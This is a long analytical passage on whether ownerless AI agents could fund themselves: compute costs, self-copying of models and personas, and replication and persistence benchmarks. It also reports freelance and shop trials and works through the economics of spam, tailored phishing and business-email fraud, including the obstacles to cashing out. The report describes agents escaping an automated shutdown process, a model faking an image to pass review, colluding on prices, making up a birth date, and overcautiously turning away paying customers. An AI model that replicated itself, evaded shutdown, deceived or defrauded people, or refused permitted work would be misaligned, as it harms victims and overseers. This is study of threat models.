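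The rent can also rise quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's hourly price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. Nebius's list price rose 17% in October. By late November the newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). An agent that ran its own model at a small profit could start losing money within a month, even if its customers and work stayed the same.

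### Copying a model and copying a "personality"

OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in January 2026, stores what distinguishes each agent in a few text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and way of communicating. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent reads this file at the start of every session. Other files can record its history and unfinished tasks. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the defining files at about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and a company that sells inference normally hosts the model.

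Copying such an agent only requires renting a machine, installing OpenClaw, transferring the files and connecting the new copy to a model. In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account at the hosting company DigitalOcean to rent a server and start a second BobClaw. Alice pays for both, so BobClaw has copied itself without being self-funding. If the transferred files include the key to a wallet, both copies can spend the money in it.

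Copying a model involves far more data than copying text files. The essay estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, a megabyte of text files would upload in about a second and the model in nine days. Between data centres, a connection a thousand times faster would move the model in about 13 minutes, so file size matters less than access to the files and to processors. A closed model's files are on its developer's protected servers, so an agent would have to steal them and then find processors to run them on. An agent that uses an open-weight model can download the files legally, but each copy that runs its own model needs another set of processors.

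Copying only the personality avoids these costs, but every copy still needs someone to supply a model. If the agent loses access to one model, it can send the same text files to another, though the new model may interpret them differently. In an April 2026 test, *persona self replication experiment*, experimenters tried to transfer a personality more thoroughly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o until an "awakened" AI persona from online communities was part of the model itself. This version then directed the training of an unmodified GPT-4o, and later of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

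The persona carried over to the new models, and the original had difficulty distinguishing a GPT-4o copy from itself. That difficulty is weak evidence that the two would perform alike over weeks of paid work. The transfer to Llama matters more here because it suggests an agent could move its personality from a company's model to one it can run itself.

### Tests of renting and installing

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the separate steps an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas:

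- Obtaining weights: taking a model's files from a protected environment.
- Obtaining resources: getting money or computing power.
- Replicating onto compute: installing a working copy on new machines.
- Persistence: keeping control of those machines and avoiding shutdown.

In one task the agent has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and complete the email and text-message confirmations. In another it has to install copies of itself on a network of machines, and each copy then has to show that it can do the same. The institute ran the tests in a closed environment and used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could, so an agent could succeed without a real host accepting its order.

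The institute tested seven leading models and counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. By this measure, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Ten attempts is generous for a task like opening an account, since a real host may block a customer after one or two suspicious attempts, as one host did to TENNET's developers.

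Renting a server was already among the easier steps. The models could navigate providers' websites, choose a machine of suitable size and pay in cryptocurrency. They had more trouble setting up copies that would keep running and stealing model weights protected by realistic defences. Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Many tried to draw the card from simple shapes. The institute expected newer models to do much better because image generators had improved since its tests.

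The institute's December 2025 trends report shows rapid overall progress across 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These success rates don't measure an agent's chance of completing the whole process, because the agent has to get through several steps in a row. If four steps each worked 60% of the time and the failures were independent, all four would work about 13% of the time.

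The leading models of mid-2025 were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at installing copies and keeping control of machines. These results matter less for an agent that copies only its personality, because it doesn't need to steal model weights. Its copies are also simpler to install than those in RepliBench's network task, which must each run a model. In this later report, the AI Security Institute doesn't score the identity check separately, so the results don't show whether newer models pass. The tests also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A pass would show only that a model could fool a simple simulated check, which is easier than satisfying a bank that compares documents with official records.

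Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether an agent that already had machines could keep itself running on them. They gave 21 model variants the job of keeping a service available on a cluster, a group of machines under common management software. The agent was part of this service, and an automatic process kept shutting down its running copies. If the agent started more copies under the existing entry in the cluster's records, the process soon shut those down too. To keep running, the agent had to create a separate entry that the process would leave alone.

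Eighteen of the 21 variants started extra copies in some runs, but only seven ever completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of its runs, or 40% when it used extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen 2.5 72B started new copies in 80% of its runs but never escaped. In one run it repeatedly raised the number of copies to nine, and the process reduced it again each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%.

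This test was narrower than the report's definition of self-replication, which includes copying the model's weights. Claude and GPT-4o run on their developers' servers, so their new deployments can only have contained the agent program. The task came with a cluster and permission to use it, so the agents did not have to rent servers or prove who they were. The report dates from February 2026, but the models in this test came out in mid-2025 or earlier. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces another replication benchmark, criticised earlier experiments for giving too little attention to limits on computing power and the money to buy it, and the same criticism applies to the Shanghai test.

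### A server and model credit bought with bitcoin

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent rented a server from LNVPS and bought credit for using an AI model from PayPerQ, according to *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, an interview with Roland Bewick. Bewick, a developer at the bitcoin-wallet company Alby, had set up the experiment. The agent also put money into a "child" agent. It paid over Lightning, a network for fast, small bitcoin payments, and neither LNVPS nor PayPerQ asked for identity documents. Alby (2026) describes these as the first autonomous purchases by an AI recorded at either company. Alby sells bitcoin software and publishes payment tools for agents, so it had an interest in the result.

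Bewick had done much of the setup beforehand. The parent agent was already Bewick's personal assistant. It had its own rented server and a way to pay for its model, as Woodhouse describes in *Paying for OpenClaw and AI Models*, and Bewick had arranged a GitHub account for it. The purchases were part of what Bewick calls an "autonomous agent onboarding project", so a person had also chosen the goal. The experiment showed that the agent could spend money on its own infrastructure, but did not test whether it could earn the money for the next bill.

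Bewick's choice of companies without identity checks also removed the hardest step in RepliBench. The reason given in the interview is that agents cannot solve captchas, upload identity cards or wait for a confirmation email. Captchas and confirmation emails may not remain obstacles, since RepliBench already included email confirmation. An identity check is harder to pass honestly because the agent has no identity of its own to prove, but it can use other sellers as long as some don't check. Requiring all cloud companies to identify their customers would make this harder.

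TENNET had automated server purchases with bitcoin ten years earlier. In Bewick's experiment, the purchase of model credit was new. PayPerQ sells access to other companies' models. If the company that develops the child agent's model stopped supplying PayPerQ, the agent would have to switch to another model, even if it still had bitcoin and a running server.

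## Bidding for paid work and covering costs

Suppose a podcast producer offers $40 on a freelance website for someone to add the show's intro and outro music to an interview. An agent looking for work pays for inference to read this listing and many others that it won't bid on. It then estimates how much computing the job would take and how likely the producer is to accept the result, and writes a bid. Some sites charge for every bid. Other freelancers will win most of the jobs the agent bids on, so it has to recover the cost of its losing bids from the jobs it gets.

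If the agent wins, it downloads the recordings, edits them, checks the result and uploads it. The producer may accept the work, ask for changes or refuse to pay. Changes require more inference for the same $40. Once the producer accepts, the site takes its commission and sends the rest, usually to a bank account or payment service in a person's name. An ownerless agent would have trouble receiving that payment, and perhaps joining the site at all, because many freelance sites check who their workers are. It could sell from its own website and take stablecoins, but it would have to attract customers without a freelance site's help.

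### The lowest sensible bid

Written out in full, the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues is

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and retries. The condition covers everything an agent does over a period such as a month, so the agent still has to work out what to charge for each job.

Let b be the cost of one bid, w the share of bids that win, c the cost of doing the work, and a the chance that the client accepts the work and pays. An agent makes 1/w bids on average for each job it wins, so winning a job costs b/w. At a price of P, a job brings in aP on average, because rejected work earns nothing. The agent therefore breaks even when aP = b/w + c, and its lowest sensible bid is

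P = (b/w + c) / a

In an invented example, each bid costs 10 cents and one bid in ten wins, so winning a job costs $1 on average. The work uses $6 of computing, which brings the total to $7. If the job pays $40, the agent needs a 17.5% chance that the client will accept the work to break even, since 17.5% of $40 is $7.

| Chance of acceptance | Average income per job won | Average result | Lowest sensible bid |
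|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1 | $6 loss | $280 |
| 17.5% | $7 | Break-even | $40 |
| 25% | $10 | $3 gain | $28 |

These figures exclude server rent. A small machine at Nebius costs $35 a month, so an agent that gains an average of $3 a job has to win 12 jobs a month to cover the rent, which takes about 120 bids. On average, clients accept the work on three of the 12 jobs and pay $120 in total, while the agent's costs, including rent, are $119. But if each client decides independently, there is a 39% chance that two or fewer accept, and the agent then cannot cover that month's costs from that month's income.

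The quantities in the formula also affect one another. A lower bid wins more often, which reduces b/w. A stronger model costs more and gets more work accepted. An agent that underestimates the work in a job will bid too low and is then more likely to win it, so estimation errors don't cancel out. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it affects human contractors too. Rejected work may also bring bad reviews, which would lower the share of later bids the agent wins.

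### How often a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the chance of acceptance, using a test built from real freelance projects. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly to buy samples of their past work. From 550 projects they kept 240, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished work. The freelancers reported a median price of $200 and a median time of 11.5 hours per project. The averages were $632.60 and 28.9 hours.

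An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for the whole set. At the same rates, Manus would have earned about $7 per project attempted. The spending limit in these early tests was $30 per project. An agent that spent a quarter of that, $7.50, on each project would have lost money, even without counting the cost of bidding.

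Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. For example, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, data collection and interactive charts. An agent that bid only for jobs like these would have a better chance of acceptance than its overall score suggests.

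Scores have since risen sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in mid-2026, 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. Part of the gain came from a better setup. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction.

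All three of the latest scores exceed the 17.5% in the invented example, but that example assumed only $6 of computing. The mid-2026 tests allowed far more, $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. Dividing those limits by the automation rates gives the lowest sensible bid for an agent that spends its full allowance and pays nothing to win the job:

| Model | Automation rate | Spending limit | Lowest bid at the full limit |
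|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |

The real figures would be lower, because the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach. Although Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, it could still be the worse choice for an agent that needs to make money, because its limit was three times as high. At the median price of $200, an agent with Opus 5.5's score would have to keep its total cost below $42.50 a project to make a profit.

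An agent also has to know its chance of acceptance before it bids. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the 3D model was malformed. In the invented example, an agent that trusted the judge's figure would bid $39 and lose about $4.50 on each job it won. The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so an agent might use a similar check to choose between two versions of its work, but not to set its price.

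Choosing short jobs would not help much either. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take humans longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The index doesn't test whether agents can find projects, win them or collect payment, and it excludes work that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean full automation, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. But the index may be too strict in one respect. It compares the agent's work with what a professional delivered at full price, and a client who pays $40 for a $200 job might settle for less.

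### Simulated shops

An agent that runs a shop doesn't have to bid for work, but it has to choose stock, set prices and keep going for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, simulates this by having an agent run a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it could not get items into the machine, searched the web for a support team that did not exist, and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". An operator could restart a real agent at that point, but an agent without an operator would keep spending money on inference for a business it had stopped running.

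The second version lasts for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it scores a model by its average final balance over five runs. Newer models also compete with one another in the simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished one contest with an average of $11,182, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. The models discussed prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

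A language model may not be the right tool for this work. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of rules for controlling inventory. Such rules cost almost nothing to run, so a competitor who used them would get better results than those four agents and spend less. An agent might do best to write a small program that applies such rules and call the language model only when something unusual happens.

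### Real shops

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude a small shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs · Project Vend* says discounts and other errors caused losses at first. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. The agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee. The customers were office workers who could send the agents requests on Slack, which is an easier market than a busy street.

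Futurism reports that one agent ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom with $1,000 while a second acted as its chief executive. The business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the journalists had talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. The kiosk was an ordinary business, unlike Freysa, whose contest offered its wallet as a prize for such manipulation.

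*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Andon Labs moved on to shops and cafés within a year. Its first in San Francisco was Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the shop's owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna interviewed and hired employees, made mistakes with their schedules, and placed large orders the shop did not need. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* puts the shop's early revenue at only $2,000. To explain this, Backlund said Luna could do each task in running a shop but might lack a strategic element. By September, according to Slashdot, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

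Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a more direct test of whether an agent can break even, because its inference costs are known. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with an OpenAI model. The café's agent, Mona, was still unprofitable in November 2026. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's inference costs at least as much as the café takes in. The café also has to pay for coffee, wages and rent. A human manager's salary could also exceed the takings of a café this quiet, so the main problem may be the lack of customers.

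### Fifteen businesses with real money

Physical shops have expenses that a self-funding agent would avoid. Andon Labs' latest trial comes closer to the kind of business such an agent might run. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser and email. It had to deliver within 24 hours, sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot, and send no unsolicited sales messages.

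All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales for $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the computing.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable earned most of its revenue from two products, energy-code permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes.

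These businesses find customers by advertising, much as freelancers find work by bidding. Every sale came through Google Ads. Fable's revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,710, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 if the average sale stayed the same, nearly enough to cover Fable's costs other than computing. This supports Andon Labs' conclusion that the models can't yet run a profitable business but are getting close.

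The trial lasted only three days, just before Christmas. In a longer one, Fable might have dropped the advertisements that didn't work, or customers might have had time to return. But an agent without an owner would have lacked several things that Andon Labs provided, including the bank account. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up. Astra asked for human help 21 times.

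### Conway's Automaton

The best-known attempt at a self-funding agent is Automaton, a free program that Sigil Wen presented in February 2026. It gives a language model a wallet and lets it rent servers, buy website addresses, publish applications and pay for inference in stablecoins. The agent can also edit its own code and switch to a newer model, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026).

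The Automaton's behaviour depends on its balance, which places it in one of four survival tiers:

- **Normal:** it uses a leading model and checks for things to do frequently.
- **Low compute:** it switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops inessential tasks.
- **Critical:** it keeps inference to a minimum and looks for any source of income.
- **Dead:** the balance is zero and the program stops.

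Cutting costs makes the agent's money last longer, but it can also make its work unprofitable. In the invented example, suppose a cheaper model reduces the computing cost of each job from $6 to $2 and the chance that the work is accepted from 25% to 7%. For each job it wins, the agent now spends $3, including bids, and takes in an average of $2.80. It loses 20 cents a job instead of gaining $3. Waiting for a suitable job might be better than taking more work with a weaker model.

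The project's rules require the agent to earn money only through honest work that people choose to pay for. But its tier depends on its balance, which a gift or fraud would raise just as a sale would. An agent in the critical tier has the most reason to ignore the rule because it is looking for any income, and it may be using a weaker model to judge what counts as honest.

Neither Wen nor an outside auditor appears to have published accounts showing that an Automaton supports itself. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, is a self-reported, first-person account of an agent called Fortune Cat, which had run for more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and paid for its own computing in USDC. An agent could run that long without any income, because at the prices of a small Nebius server and the cheap MiMo-V2.5 model, 230 hours would cost less than $80, which its owner could have deposited at the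 start. Proving that an agent funds itself would require a record that separates customers' payments from the owner's deposits, over a period long enough to use up the original money.

### Customers, speculators and donors

Truth Terminal shows why the source of the money matters. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created the chatbot, which posts on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October someone launched a meme coin based on its posts, Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and people sent some of the tokens to its wallet. As the price rose, the wallet's value passed a million dollars, and the BBC called the chatbot a "crypto millionaire" in a 2025 headline.

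Truth Terminal could pay for a great deal of inference with this money. It would count as self-funding under the formula of Qu and colleagues, because donations can cover a server bill as well as customers' payments can. But donations and a coin's price depend on attention, so a thousand copies of Truth Terminal would not each receive $50,000, even though a thousand copies of an agent that edits podcasts could each find some work. An agent that tries to sell a large amount of a meme coin at once may also get much less than its quoted value.

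Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in 2024, relies entirely on speculation. Each agent issues its own token and has to raise enough money to reproduce. An agent that fails is supposed to delete itself. The agents promote their tokens on social media, so their success depends on persuading people that the price will rise. An agent that trades on stock or cryptocurrency markets instead doesn't need fans, but it can lose the money for its server in a single bad trade.

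Publishing falls somewhere between these and ordinary work. Qu and colleagues mention a LinkedIn post by a developer who reported that an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. If its costs matched those of the small server and MiMo-V2.5, about $57 a week, it would have made a profit of about $143. The report covers only one week, and the operators of a website that pays for readers may stop paying when they notice thousands of machine-written posts.

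### Hiring other agents and people

An agent can also pay someone else to do part of a job. Buying from another agent that sells a service through x402 requires neither a bid nor a contract. But the market is small. By Bitquery's count, the median seller on Base took in enough during August 2026 to pay for about two days of a $35-a-month server.

Agents need people to do physical work, and can hire them through a website called RentAHuman. Qu and colleagues cite the site as an early example of AI systems becoming employers, but don't report how many tasks agents have paid for there. The number of people registered on such a site would be a poor substitute for completed payments as a measure of how much work agents offer, because it shows only how many people want the work. Andon Labs' experiments provide a few confirmed cases, in which its vending agents paid for restocking and Luna took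 on shop staff. Andon Labs had arranged the business and supplied the money in both cases.

Hiring people could help a weak agent break even, because it could sell work that it can't do itself. Suppose it spends $1 on bids to win the $40 podcast job, pays an audio editor $25 and spends $2 on inference to check the result. If clients accept 90% of the work, the agent takes in an average of $36 per job and spends $28, leaving $8. That is more than it gained by doing the editing itself with a 25% chance of acceptance. Below 70% acceptance it would lose money, because it owes the editor $25 whether or not the client pays. It could also lose its margin if the client and the editor find each other, which is hard to prevent if both use the same freelance site.

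## Spam, phishing and fraud as income

An honest agent has to satisfy most of its clients. A spammer, who sends unsolicited messages in bulk, can fail with almost every recipient and still make money, because each message costs so little. The profit from a campaign is

profit = messages × delivery rate × response rate × margin − costs

The delivery rate is the share of messages that the recipients' mail servers accept. The response rate is the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, and the margin is what the spammer keeps from each sale. If a successful theft counts as a sale, the formula also fits phishing, in which the sender tries to get a password or a payment by posing as someone the recipient trusts.

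### What one spam campaign earned

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured a campaign sent by Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the computers sending the mail. They changed the links in the messages to lead to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy website. The copy took no money, so they counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

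In 26 days, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 of them reached that page.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages | 347.6 million |
| Delivery rate | 23.8%, or 82.7 million messages |
| Response rate | 28 sales, about one for every 3 million messages delivered |
| Margin | About $49, half the average order of $98 |
| Income | About $1,370 |
| Cost of sending at the market price | More than $25,000 |

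The margin is based on an equal split of the price between the spammer and the pharmacy, which was close to the usual commission. A spammer who paid the market price for sending, just under $80 per million messages, would have lost more than $23,000. Kanich and colleagues calculated that sending would be profitable only at about a twentieth of that price.

Storm still kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers' explanation is that its operators were using hijacked computers to advertise for themselves, so their main expense was the work of two or three programmers. The study covered only about 1.5% of the network. If that sample was typical, the whole campaign would have sold about $3.5 million of goods in a year of continuous sending. The researchers warned strongly against applying the rates they measured to other campaigns.

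An agent without a botnet would have to use its own server or pay somebody to send its mail, and mail companies quickly block servers that send spam. Some of Storm's computers were added to a widely used blocklist during the study, typically within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions. Content filters stopped much of the remaining spam. Gmail put fewer than one in 14,000 of the researchers' test messages in the inbox. The agent would also have to keep its website running, since a tenth of the visits came between a week and a month after the email.

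### The banks behind the shops

Several of the same researchers then looked for the weakest point in the spam business. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind them and made more than 100 purchases.

The shops could replace most of what they needed cheaply and easily. A website name could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out servers. Banks were much scarcer, and just three handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software in the study. The researchers found no provider that would open a new card-payment account in less than five days, and the providers held back part of the money in case of trouble. Over the next four months many shops changed banks, but the researchers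 saw only one new bank.

Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Investigators could keep a list of the banks up to date with a modest number of test purchases, probably faster than the shops could find new ones.

An agent can receive stablecoins without a bank, which makes this measure less effective against it. But a person who buys pills from an email is more likely to have a card than a crypto wallet, so an agent that takes only stablecoins would lose many sales.

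### How much spam is machine-written

Criminals already use language models widely. A Columbia University study, reported in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, estimated that models wrote at least 51% of the spam in its collection by April 2025. The share was only about 14% for business email fraud, in which the sender typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

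Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and remove mistakes. They also had models produce several versions of the same email. This may raise the delivery rate in the formula, but it saves little on writing, because the cost of writing one text was already negligible when spread over millions of recipients.

Language models could make more difference to work that spammers previously could not afford to do for every recipient. A model can look up a person, write a message that mentions their job, and answer their replies for days.

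### Phishing tests on people

The newest controlled study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026), tested the effect of personal detail in phishing emails. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the emails at four levels of detail, from the name of the recipient's workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. When 180 American workers judged 1,436 of these emails, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling between the least and the most personal emails. Details that were wrong or did not fit the recipient's work made participants suspicious and less likely to choose to open it. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so they may behave differently at work.

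*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) recorded real clicks on emails sent to 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. For the tailored emails, a program searched the web for each recipient's address, and language models summarised the results and wrote the message.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
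|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The study itself gives 10.0% for the emails tailored by a model, because it divides those clicks by emails sent. By either measure, tailoring more than doubled the click rate. Click rates did not clearly differ between generic emails written by a person and those written by a model, which fits the view that better prose alone adds little.

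People were still much better at tailoring emails, but they took nearly 12 hours to write 100. The automated process took about 45 seconds per email and cost less than 3 cents, including the web searches. If the human writers had earned $20 an hour, each click on their emails would have cost about $10, compared with about 30 cents for the model's.

The recipients with the most material about them online were the least likely to click. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long material and lost the specific details that make an email convincing. A more capable model might not have this problem. Click rates may also be higher outside the study. According to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, the recipients had all received security training and knew in advance that they were taking part.

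A smaller experiment found that models and human experts were equally effective at phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% when a person helped the model. The journal article appeared in June 2026, but *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* had already reported the same results in 2024.

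With about 25 people in each group, 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, so a test this small could have missed even a large difference between models and experts. Czybik and colleagues' test is a better guide because it was far larger, although its human-tailored group had only 99 people. Click rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a test on 36,699 people in which untailored model-written emails reached click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

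### From clicks to money

None of these studies measured theft, so they leave out the last part of the formula. The last row of the table applies Storm's sales rate and margin to both kinds of email, as a rough comparison to show how much the result depends on that part.

| | Storm's pharmacy spam at the market price | Emails tailored by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per million messages | $80 | $30,000 |
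| Visits per million messages | 30 | 100,000 |
| Cost per visit | $2.64 | 30 cents |
| Income per visit | 13 cents | 13 cents |

Tailoring makes each message cost 375 times as much but cuts the cost of each visit to about a ninth. An agent that used tailored emails to sell pills would still lose 17 cents per visit, before paying to send the mail or run the website. The comparison is between university staff in the 2020s and the general public in 2008, so the exact figures mean little. The amount the agent gains from each success matters more. If one click in a thousand led to a successful theft, the agent would need to gain $300 from each theft to cover the cost of the emails. Tailored messages are therefore much better suited to fraud than to selling cheap goods.

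Fraud on that scale often requires a conversation with the victim, which used to be the expensive part. A fraudster who answers by hand has to concentrate on the victims most likely to pay. *Send to which account?* (2025) tested a defensive system in which a language model replies to scammers to waste their time and collect information. Its conversations lasted an average of 12.2 turns over 10.9 days, which gives some idea of what models could do for fraudsters. Assuming 50,000 input tokens per turn, the input for a conversation of that length would cost about 9 cents with the cheap MiMo-V2.5 model. A person who spent five minutes on each reply would need about an hour.

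At 9 cents a conversation, an agent could afford to answer everybody who writes back. The test shows that a model can sustain a long exchange cheaply, but it is weak evidence that a model could persuade a wary accountant to send money, because the scammers in the test wanted to keep talking in the hope of being paid.

### Five per cent of business email fraud

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated in 2024 that 5% of the market for business email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports losses of $2.9 billion from 21,489 complaints about such fraud. Five per cent of that is $145 million, whereas METR's estimate implies a market of at least $4 billion. Unreported losses could make up the difference. But criminals earn less than victims lose, because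 banks sometimes recover the money and accomplices take a share.

The average loss per complaint was about $135,000. To take 5% of the market, agents would have to succeed about 1,070 times a year, or three times a day, despite several obstacles.

Agents that commit fraud would compete with human criminals, who can buy the same models at the same prices. The Columbia figures show that some already use them. Human criminals also have accomplices and experience. An agent's main advantage is that it has no wages to pay, but a criminal who automates the work gains most of that advantage too. Cheaper fraud might increase the total amount stolen, but that alone would not give agents a share.

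In Czybik and colleagues' test, the university's commercial filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails, though the researchers note that the sender names would have exposed the campaign if anyone had looked for them. An agent that sends many similar emails would create patterns of this kind, and would have to keep changing its methods as filters caught up. Business email fraud needs fewer messages than pill-selling, so it is harder to spot by volume. A company can still stop the theft after the email arrives, for instance by phoning the supplier on a known number before changing any payment details.

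**Cashing out** is probably the largest obstacle for an ownerless agent. Companies usually pay suppliers by bank transfer, so an agent without a bank account would need a person to receive the money and turn it into cryptocurrency, and that person could keep it. The agent could ask for stablecoins instead, but a supplier that suddenly wants cryptocurrency will make many accounts departments suspicious, and the issuer can freeze the tokens once the victim reports the theft. An agent with an operator avoids much of this difficulty if the operator already has a way to receive stolen money.

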